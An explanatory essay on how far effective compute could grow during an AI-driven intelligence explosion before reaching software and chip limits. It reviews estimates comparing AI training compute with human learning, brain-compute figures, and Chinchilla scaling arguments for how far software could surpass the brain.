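# How far effective compute could grow before an intelligence explosion reaches software and hardware limits

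## Effective compute and the limits on its growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think automating AI research could trigger one, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

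An intelligence explosion has to stop eventually, because software can get only so much out of a given amount of computation, and a chip can get only so much computation out of a joule of energy. If AI is already near those limits when the explosion begins, the explosion will be small, but if they are far off, AI could end up far beyond human ability. Researchers measure the distance to the limits in a unit called effective compute.

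### What effective compute measures

Suppose a company can use 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a chip, to train a model on data. Its researchers then find better methods, so that training a model of any given ability takes a tenth as many operations. Without buying more chips or using more operations, the company can now build a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the old methods, so its effective compute has risen tenfold.

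Effective compute generally means physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software since some reference date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it this way. "Software" here covers every source of AI progress other than more computation, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and techniques for getting more out of a finished model. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), write the efficiency gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieved with C. If f(C) is 10, for example, the new method needs a tenth of the operations. Writing the gain as a function of C allows it to differ between small and large training runs, which it sometimes does.

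*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that anyone who wants a number for effective compute must first choose a measure of performance, and that a new method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten on one test and a factor of three on another. This makes effective compute harder to measure than a plain count of operations.

Researchers count effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, partly because the numbers are unwieldy otherwise. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the largest AI experiments gained a factor of 300,000 from more computation and 25 from better algorithms, or 7.5 million in all. Gains from separate sources add when counted in OOMs, so this is 5.5 plus 1.4, or 6.9. The more fundamental reason for using OOMs is that AI capability has tended to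 improve by similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so a count of OOMs is a very rough count of steps in capability.

### Three feedback loops

Effective compute can grow through either of its factors, and AI could push on both. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research nonprofit of that name, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI systems work on:

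- Software. AI systems do the research and engineering of an AI company, which yields better AI systems, which do the research better.
- Chip technology. AI systems do the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then turns out better chips.
- Chip production. AI systems and robots build and run the factories, down to mining the raw materials, and so produce more chips.

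The loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while fine-tuning and similar work on an existing model takes less. New chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because factories have to adopt it and then produce enough chips to matter. Building a new factory takes years. These are typical figures, and each covers several kinds of work that can take different amounts of time. For example, a chip designer can often send a new design straight to production, while ASML has to build and install a new machine before it can be used to make chips.

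The world's stock of chips hardly changes over a span of months, so in that time AI can add to its own progress only through better software, running on chips that companies already own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds physical compute fixed for this reason. Even if AI systems mastered software and chip research on the same day, software would probably improve first, since it could go through several rounds of improvement before the first improved chips arrived. AI systems will probably master software research sooner anyway, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can train them on records of their own work. Chip research requires physical experiments, and much of the knowledge behind it passes from master to apprentice at other firms.

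Davidson and Houlden assume a fixed stock of chips in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They call this assumption conservative because companies would most likely keep adding chips while the software improved.

### More ability, or the same ability for less

The company in the example can either spend its full 10^26 FLOP to get a more capable model, which is an upward gain, or rebuild the old model with 10^25 FLOP, which is a downward gain. These gains diverge over many OOMs, though they look equivalent for a factor of ten. Ten OOMs upward would mean that a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that once would have taken 10^36. Ten OOMs downward would mean building the old model with 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in seconds.

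Better software can reduce the computation needed for a given ability only so far. Davidson and Houlden observe that no software will ever get the thinking of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. Nor will anyone train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, uses for a single pass through its network, which is roughly what it takes to produce one word. This limit leaves open how much software could improve in an explosion on a fixed chip stock, where the data centres stay at full size and what matters is how much ability they could support. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level and need about as much computation to run as today's systems.

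Davidson and Houlden accordingly state their estimate of the remaining room as an upward one, and think the downward room could be much smaller. However, the evidence mostly concerns downward gains. A common way to measure software progress is to track the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and some of that fall has no upward counterpart. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training computation, a downward gain of about thirtyfold. But the teacher had to be trained first, and the computation used to train it usually isn't counted. Distillation doesn't give a company with a fixed budget abilities beyond those of the best model it can already train.

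### Training a model and running it

"Efficiency" is also ambiguous because it can refer to training a model or running one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the word for the computation needed to do either at a given level of performance. Training efficiency determines how good a model a company can build, and runtime efficiency determines how many copies of it the company can run.

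Improvements in training efficiency usually improve runtime efficiency too. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the amount of data, a formula that Ho and colleagues use in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). If parameters and data grow in step, doubling training computation makes the model larger by a factor of √2, about 1.4. If training efficiency doubles instead, the company gets the ability of that larger model without the extra size, so its model takes √2 times less computation to run than an equally able one trained with the old methods. By this rule, which Davidson and Houlden also use, a gain of two orders of magnitude in training efficiency yields a gain of about one order of magnitude in runtime efficiency.

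Tadepalli uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research labour, in researcher-equivalents, that a fixed stock of chips supplies at the current runtime efficiency. This suits the paper's purpose, since an automated laboratory gets its labour from running models. But figures in this sense are not comparable with figures in the training sense, and the difference matters because more copies of a model are a poor substitute for a better model. Tadepalli illustrates this by saying that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires growth in both the supply of automated labour and the range of tasks that labour can perform. Davidson and Houlden measure their distance to the limit in training efficiency, which most directly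 affects how capable the models become.

### Limits, distance and speed

The simplest models of an intelligence explosion have no limit on growth, and they give absurd results. If software doubles in four months, then in two, then in one, and the doubling time keeps halving, the times add up to only eight months, by which point software has doubled infinitely many times. Researchers have to add a ceiling to estimate where a real explosion would stop.

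A physical limit is one set by the laws of nature. For example, erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. An effective limit is the point beyond which nobody can improve an input in practice, and it may be well below the physical limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, expect software, chip technology and chip production each to level off at an effective limit. They can start from known physics for chips, but they have no comparable law for software, so there they start from the human brain, a working example of efficient learning.

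They leave regulation and other human constraints out of their estimates because physical limits are easier to analyse. They also warn that progress could slow long before any limit, for instance through diminishing returns. So even if the limits are far away, AI may not reach them.

The distance to the limits does not determine how fast effective compute grows towards them. Five OOMs take five years at a tenfold rise per year and six months at ten times that pace. The pace depends mostly on the strength of the feedback, meaning whether doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. But if progress is accelerating, a more distant limit gives it longer to accelerate, so the top speed is higher as well as the final level. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum pace at about a hundred times the recent one, with effective compute doubling every day or so.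 A thousandfold rise, which now takes about three years, would then take ten days. Forethought offers this figure as a bound on what is conceivable, and its evidence is thin. It cites the fact that developers could test some improvements to finished models within a day, and that fruit flies, whose brains are a sort of computer, can double their numbers in days.

### A year of AI progress

OOMs are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them into years of AI progress. The effective compute used to train leading models has recently grown about tenfold, or one OOM, a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat one OOM as a year of progress. They assume that more computation and better software each contributed half an OOM a year, a factor of about 3.2. A year of overall progress from software alone therefore requires two years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate. For a sense of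 scale, OpenAI took three years to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach its reasoning model o3.

The conversion between OOMs and years of progress is approximate. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden count a year as four doublings, a factor of 16 rather than 10, so ten years of room become forty doublings, or about 12 OOMs. The tenfold rate itself may be too low. A later guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software alone improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and if so, each OOM of room is worth less than a year. The conversion also assumes that the next tenfold rise will add as much ability as earlier ones did. Davidson and Houlden admit that this could be too generous, since companies may have to use much of their computation to produce good training data, or too cautious, if someone finds methods that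 make better use of scale.

### Where the counting starts

Davidson and Houlden measure the distance to the limits from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research and development. They call such AI ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). They stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour by a factor of 900. Real systems would have different strengths from human researchers, so the definition covers any AI with the same effect on the pace of progress.

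The number 900 is roughly what a large company's chips could support. Suppose the company runs ASARA at 10^21 FLOP per second, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15, and ASARA does as much research per operation as the brain. The chips could then do the work of a million human researchers, or a thousand for each of a thousand researchers.

The choice of definition affects how much room for growth remains. A weaker definition, such as a tenfold rise in research labour, would set the starting point earlier and leave more room. A much stronger one, such as a 100,000-fold rise, would set it after a good part of the explosion had already happened. ASARA has not yet been reached. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI did 26% of the research and development work on its own in August 2026, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. They judge that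 the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion.

How far effective compute could rise from there depends on software and chips. The room for software improvement is the number of OOMs of training efficiency between ASARA and the effective limit, with chips held fixed. Davidson and colleagues measure chip improvement in floating-point operations per joule of energy (FLOP/J), so that more efficient chips count separately from a larger power supply. Software and chip efficiency multiply in effective compute, so their OOMs add. An explosion that improved only software would be limited to the software gains, while one that also improved chip technology could add the chip gains, at the slower pace at which factories turn new designs into chips.

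## The gap between AI training and human learning

A person can become an expert AI researcher by about the age of thirty, while also learning to walk, talk and cook. If training an equally able AI takes far more computation than that person's brain performs in thirty years, then far more efficient training must be possible, because people already learn that efficiently. Davidson and Houlden use this comparison for the first half of their estimate of how much software could improve, then add any gains that might be possible beyond the brain's efficiency.

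Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. In what they call a "very toy calculation", they assume that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). An earlier note by Davidson and colleagues used the same human figure but compared it with 10^29 FLOP, which gave a gap of 5 OOMs. That note assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Because the brain's computation and the computation needed to train ASARA are both uncertain, Davidson and Houlden put the gap at 2–6 OOMs, or a factor of 100 to 1 million.

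A brain learns while it runs, so the computation needed to train it is its running speed multiplied by the time it spends learning. Training an AI system, by contrast, takes much more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and needed about 10^19, a billion times more, to train. The ratio happens to be the same for thirty years of human learning and one second of running a brain, because thirty years is about a billion seconds.

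The 4-OOM gap depends on four premises:

1. A computer could do what a brain does with about 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. ASARA, once trained, gets as much research out of each operation as an expert's brain does.
3. Thirty years of one person's life is the right measure of what human learning costs, without the evolution that produced the brain.
4. Training ASARA takes about 10^28 FLOP.

### How much computation a brain does

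Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He gives most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. These suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is enough. He puts less trust in estimates that take a part of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole, partly because nobody knows how similar the rest of the brain is to that part. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

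The gap depends heavily on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right for the brain's compute. At 10^13 FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning takes 10^22 FLOP and ASARA's training is 6 OOMs less efficient. At 10^17, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP and the gap is 2 OOMs. Uncertainty about the brain is therefore enough to produce Davidson and Houlden's whole range of 2–6 OOMs, even with ASARA's training compute held fixed. At 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP and ASARA would already learn a hundred times more efficiently than a person.

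Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second is an estimate of how much compute would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He doesn't claim that it's the minimum, or that the brain literally performs that many chip-like operations. He points out that it's generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it's necessary. If a computer could match the brain with less, then human learning uses less compute than this estimate implies, and the gap is larger. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, uses 10^14 FLOP per second, which lowers the estimate for a lifetime to 10^23 FLOP and widens the gap to 5 OOMs.

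There are also reasons to suspect the true figure is higher. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. His estimate is still a much better starting point than a guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### What ASARA gets out of each operation

Comparing the compute used for AI training and human learning is fair only if both produce equally useful results. A company could use 10^28 FLOP to train an AI that does an expert's work but needs far more computation than a brain to do it, so comparing training alone would miss part of the brain's advantage. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that ASARA matches a human expert per unit of computation at runtime.

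They have no measurement to support this assumption. They chose it because, with a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, it gives a large company the labour of roughly a million researchers, which their definition of ASARA implies. So the assumption depends on the brain estimate. If Greenblatt is right that the brain needs only 10^14 FLOP per second, the same chips at the brain's efficiency would do the work of ten million experts. An ASARA that did the work of only a million would then be ten times less efficient than a brain to run, as well as 100,000 times less efficient to train.

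A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a model that uses a trillion parameters per token could produce about 500 tokens per second. That's much faster than anyone talks, but an AI might have to write out a lot of reasoning to match a few seconds of an expert's thought. Nobody can check this until ASARA exists, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's computation could be worth more or less than a brain's.

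It's hard to convert a difference in runtime compute into OOMs of training efficiency. Suppose ASARA needs 10^16 FLOP per second to do one expert's work. It still takes 10,000 times as much compute to train as a brain, but now it also takes ten times as much to run. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold gain in runtime efficiency comes with a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, so the runtime shortfall could add up to 2 OOMs to the gap. It could also add nothing, because the 4 OOMs of training efficiency needed to match the brain would, by the same rule, cut runtime compute a hundredfold, which is more than the tenfold reduction needed. If ASARA instead needs only 10^14 FLOP per second, some of its training compute may have gone into reducing its runtime compute, and the 4 OOMs could overstate the gap by up to 2.

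### What evolution contributed

The figure of 10^24 FLOP includes only computation after birth. But babies are born with a learning algorithm, a rough plan of the brain's wiring and a set of instincts, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to develop. One could therefore compare growing up to fine-tuning a model that evolution has already trained. Leaving evolution out would then be like reporting the compute used for fine-tuning and ignoring the much larger training run before it.

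The genome is too small to hold a trained brain, which weakens this objection. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's capacity at no more than about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections whose strengths change as a person learns, or 100,000 for every bit. A child can inherit a good way of learning and some useful biases, but has to learn nearly all the detail.

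The AI side of the comparison also leaves out the search for good learning methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long and expensive run. Davidson and Houlden's 10^28 FLOP covers only the run that produces ASARA. If they included evolution in the human total, they would also have to include decades of AI research in the AI total.

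The objection does hold, though, against the stronger conclusion that AI researchers can find a very efficient learning method with the computation they have. The brain proves that such a method exists, but evolution's search for it was enormous. The gap also shrinks if some of what evolution did really is a substitute for training. If an AI needed nine extra lifetimes' worth of computation to learn what a baby gets from its genes, human learning would count as 10^25 FLOP, and the gap would be 3 OOMs.

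### What it would cost to train ASARA

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is that of Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the 10^28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA, and 1/200 of the 10^29 in the earlier note. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach 10^28 FLOP around the middle of 2027 and 10^29 in late 2028.

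Companies rarely publish these figures, so the largest known training run may not be the largest. An unofficial estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a 2028 model at 2 × 10^28. If that estimate is right, 10^28 is a reasonable guess for an ASARA that arrives in 2027 or 2028.

The guess of 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 looks too high. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company gave no figure in FLOP, but if each of 100,000 chips sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's older H100 chip, three months of training would come to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^29 at that rate would take about thirty years. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says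 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans for 400,000 chips next, which on the same assumptions would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

Even a perfect record of the largest training runs wouldn't be enough to predict how much compute ASARA will need, because that also depends on the software. Transformer notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Better methods could bring ASARA within reach at 10^27 FLOP. The gap with human learning would then be only 3 OOMs, because developers would already have made some of the improvements needed to match the brain's methods. ASARA might arrive sooner in that case, but software would have less room to improve afterwards.

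### How far each input moves the gap

The gap in OOMs is the exponent of ASARA's training compute minus the exponent of the compute used in human learning, so 28 − 24 = 4. A tenfold change in most of the inputs therefore changes the gap by one OOM.

| Input | Value used | Gap if ten times lower | Gap if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | 10^15 FLOP per second | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
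| Time spent learning | 10^9 seconds | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| ASARA's training cost | 10^28 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
| Computation ASARA needs to do one expert's work | 10^15 FLOP per second | 2 to 4 OOMs | 4 to 6 OOMs |

The time spent learning is the only input known well, since counting only waking hours would change it by just a third. The brain estimate matters most because it could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Errors can also add up. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP per second and ASARA takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the gap falls to 1 OOM. If the figures are 10^13 and 10^29, it rises to 7. Davidson and Houlden's range of 2–6 OOMs leaves out these combinations, which is reasonable because it is only meant to cover the plausible cases.

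When Davidson posted the Forethought paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic complained that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. Davidson largely agreed about the gains beyond the brain, some of which he called "especially ungrounded". But he counted the gap between ASARA and human learning among the paper's real evidence, because a much larger or smaller gap should change how long people expect a software explosion to last. He seems right. The inputs are rough, but researchers can debate and improve each one, and a tenfold error in any one of them would not close the gap. With current training compute, 3 or 4 OOMs looks like a better central guess than 5.

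### Running human-level minds on existing chips

Greenblatt makes a similar argument about running AI systems rather than training them, in reply to the worry that algorithmic efficiency has a limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a human brain uses about 10^14, then one H100 running software as efficient as the brain could support ten human-level minds. The chip rents for about $2 an hour, so each mind would cost about 20 cents an hour. Greenblatt concludes that the chips the industry already produces could run tens of millions of such minds.

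The number would be higher today. The world's AI chips are now equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. That would be enough to run 200 million minds at Greenblatt's figure, 20 million at the 10^15 FLOP per second that Davidson and Houlden use, and anywhere from 200,000 to 2 billion across Carlsmith's range. No single company has all of these chips, but a tenth of them could run two million minds at 10^15 FLOP per second each, which fits Chan and colleagues' estimate that one leading developer could sustain at least millions of top researchers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

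These numbers are counts of minds as capable as a person, so they aren't comparable with counts of AI agents. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI estimates nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. But that is an upper bound for agents running on cheap models, which can do much less than a human expert.

Dividing a chip's speed by a brain's also assumes, as Carlsmith does, that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its chips busy. These can be serious obstacles. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, so Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. AI systems can avoid some of this because many copies of one model can share a single set of parameters across a group of chips. Bogaart and colleagues add that chips can improve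 at running AI models by much more than their FLOP per second would suggest. So ten minds per chip could be too many or too few, even if the brain estimate is right.

Greenblatt's argument needs fewer assumptions than the comparison of training compute, because it doesn't depend on how long people take to learn, what evolution contributed or how much compute ASARA will take to train. It gives good reason to think that existing chips have the raw speed to run a very large number of human-level minds, and so that software could improve a lot without more chips.

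We can't use the brain's runtime compute to work out how many OOMs of training efficiency remain, because a mind that runs on 10^14 FLOP per second might have taken 10^24 FLOP to train, or 10^34. One H100 would run ten copies of it in either case. At most, we can use the brain's runtime compute to estimate roughly how much runtime efficiency could improve. If ASARA needs 10^15 FLOP per second to do an expert's work and a brain needs 10^14, software could become ten times more efficient to run before it matched the brain. By the square-root rule, that gain would correspond to about 2 OOMs of training efficiency, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

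## How far software could go beyond the human brain

The brain is unlikely to be the most efficient possible learner. A future AI researcher spends years of childhood and school learning things that have nothing to do with AI, and the brain has to grow from cells and fit inside a skull. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate that software could become 4–10 OOMs more efficient than the brain before it reaches its effective limit, on top of the 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning. This is the bigger part of their total, and they admit that it involves a fair amount of guesswork.

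### Seven ways to beat the brain

To get this range, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways AI training could improve on human learning, guess the size of each gain, and multiply the guesses. The first three concern the data a brain learns from, the next three concern the brain itself, and the last concerns how well brains work together.

| Factor | Gain | In OOMs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | 10–100,000 | 1–5 | The brain has far more synapses than one lifetime of experience can train well |
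| Relevance of data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | An expert spends at most 8 hours a day on learning that is relevant to AI research, and probably much less |
| Data quality | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 | People learn much faster from excellent teachers, and AI could prepare even better material, including examples of superhuman work |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 | Signals in the brain travel slowly, the brain can't use the same weights in several places, and each synapse responds only to what happens near it |
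| Human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | Combining the mutations that make some people cleverer than others might add more than 100 IQ points |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome has room only for a fairly simple algorithm |
| Coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | People have to cooperate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states directly |

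A factor of 3 is about half an OOM, so the low ends add up to 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 OOMs. The high ends add up to 5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top to 10. Adding the gap of 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain gives 6–16 OOMs. Their simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely, so the average is 11. Davidson and colleagues use the same 4–10 OOMs in their note but add them to a gap of 5 OOMs, which gives 9–15, with a midpoint of 12.

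Three of the seven ranges have some arithmetic behind them. An AI can learn 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person who learns for 8, so relevance contributes at least a factor of 3. The top of that range, 10, would mean the expert averages 2.4 hours of relevant learning a day. That average may be too high, because someone who has put 10,000 hours into AI research by the age of thirty has spent less than 4% of their life on it, which would make the factor about 26. But an AI researcher also needs to be able to read, reason and understand the world, so a lot of the learning that looks irrelevant is useful.

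For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. A hundred points would then take a little over three doublings, or about ten times as much computation. The third calculation, for undertraining, is much more elaborate. The other four ranges are guesses about things nobody has measured. For example, Davidson and Houlden give good reasons to think that freedom from biological constraints would help, but they also mention that AI chips have their own constraints, such as the speed of memory access. Evolution could also shape the brain's hardware and algorithm together, whereas a software explosion would have to use existing chips.

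### The undertrained brain

Undertraining contributes up to 5 of the 14 OOMs, twice as much as any other factor. The argument comes from research on language models, where training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that size and data should grow in proportion, and they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens of data per parameter.

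The brain is far from this balance. Davidson and Houlden count its roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that it takes in one data point per second for thirty years. That gives about 10^9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses.

To find out how much computation this wastes, they put the brain into the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The formula is:

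L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of data points. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second and third terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Davidson and Houlden report that Tamay Besiroglu wrote code for this calculation and found a saving of 4.5 OOMs. They don't print the steps, so what follows is a reconstruction from the published constants:

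1. With N = 10^14 and D = 10^9, the size penalty is 0.007 and the data penalty is 1.240, so the loss is 2.94. Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from a lack of data, which means that most of the synapses hardly help.
2. The next step is to find the cheapest model with the same loss. Computation is proportional to N × D, and for a given loss this is smallest when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. The two penalties have to add up to 1.247 as before, so they become 0.563 for size and 0.684 for data.
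3. Solving for N and D gives a model with about 2.5 × 10^8 parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 data points.
4. Training that model takes 6 × N × D, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. By the same rule the brain used 6 × 10^23, which is close to the usual estimate of 10^24 for a lifetime of learning. The saving is a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

The model that takes less compute to train has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the brain and needs about eight times as much data. An H100 chip running at its peak speed could train it in under four hours.

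The published constants are known to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions noticeably worse. But the choice of constants hardly affects the answer for the brain:

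| Constants | Parameters | Data points | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 2.5 × 10^8 | 8.4 × 10^9 | 4.7 OOMs |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 3.5 × 10^8 | 8.3 × 10^9 | 4.5 OOMs |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.9 × 10^8 | 7.0 × 10^9 | 4.7 OOMs |

The unrounded constants give the same 4.5 orders of magnitude as the Forethought paper, so the arithmetic is right. But the formula is for language models and may not apply to brains.

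### Whether the formula applies to brains

If it did, a model with 250 million parameters would be as capable as a person. Models of about that size have existed for years. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 256 million parameters, trained on 5.1 billion tokens, somewhat less data than the calculation calls for. Even the paper's model with 2.7 billion parameters scored only 56% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test on which guessing scores 50%.

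Chinchilla is an even more awkward case for the formula. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly what the same rule gives for a human lifetime. Because Chinchilla had a nearly ideal balance of size and data, the formula gives it a much lower loss than the brain. That would imply it was far more capable than any human expert, but it could not have done an AI researcher's job.

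Part of the explanation is that the formula only predicts how well a model guesses the next token of text, and people are surprisingly bad at that. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in web text. The participants were right 29% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters was more accurate than every one of them, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. The comparison is a bit unfair to people, who aren't used to text that is cut into tokens, and the gap became much smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Still, a model with 250 million parameters may well match a person at next-token prediction. That wouldn't make it equal to a person at anything else, so a model that reaches the same loss with less compute won't necessarily have the same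 abilities.

Applying the formula to the brain also means extrapolating far beyond the data behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and most were trained on at least a few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula seemed to fail only for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which they left out of their main fit. The brain's ratio is 40,000 times lower than that. The five runs did worse than expected, and if the same were true of a brain, undertraining would be even more wasteful than the formula implies. But nobody knows why those runs did so badly or whether a brain would have the same problem.

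Researchers still widely use the Chinchilla approach (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026), but long extrapolations from it can go wrong even for language models. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. When both formulas were fitted to only a limited selection of training runs, Chinchilla's error on runs far outside that selection was about six times the other formula's. When both were fitted to the full set, they did about equally well on those same runs.

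The assumption that the brain takes in one data point per second is also weak. A second of sight, sound and touch surely contains more information than a fragment of a word, although much of it repeats the previous second. If the brain takes in ten data points per second and still performs 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, the saving calculated with the rounded constants falls from almost 5 OOMs to about 3. At a hundred per second, it falls to 1.3, close to the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. Nobody knows how to count the data points in human experience, so it's hard to rule out any of these values.

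The brain's imbalance could still make sense for an animal. The small model needs 8.4 billion data points to do what the formula predicts a brain-sized model can do with 1 billion. At one per second, 8.4 billion data points would take about 270 years to collect. It would be absurd for an AI company to use 47,000 times as much computation to save that much data, but an animal can grow more synapses and can't live for another two centuries. Davidson and Houlden similarly attribute undertraining to organisms' short lives, and they concede that the best balance for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's. An AI could avoid this limit by gathering experience in many copies at once. But if the brain's size is what allows it to learn so much from so little data, a much smaller AI might lose more ability than the formula predicts.

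### An upward gain or a downward one

The undertraining calculation gives a downward gain because it holds the loss fixed and reduces the computation, whereas Davidson and Houlden state their orders of magnitude (OOMs) as upward gains.

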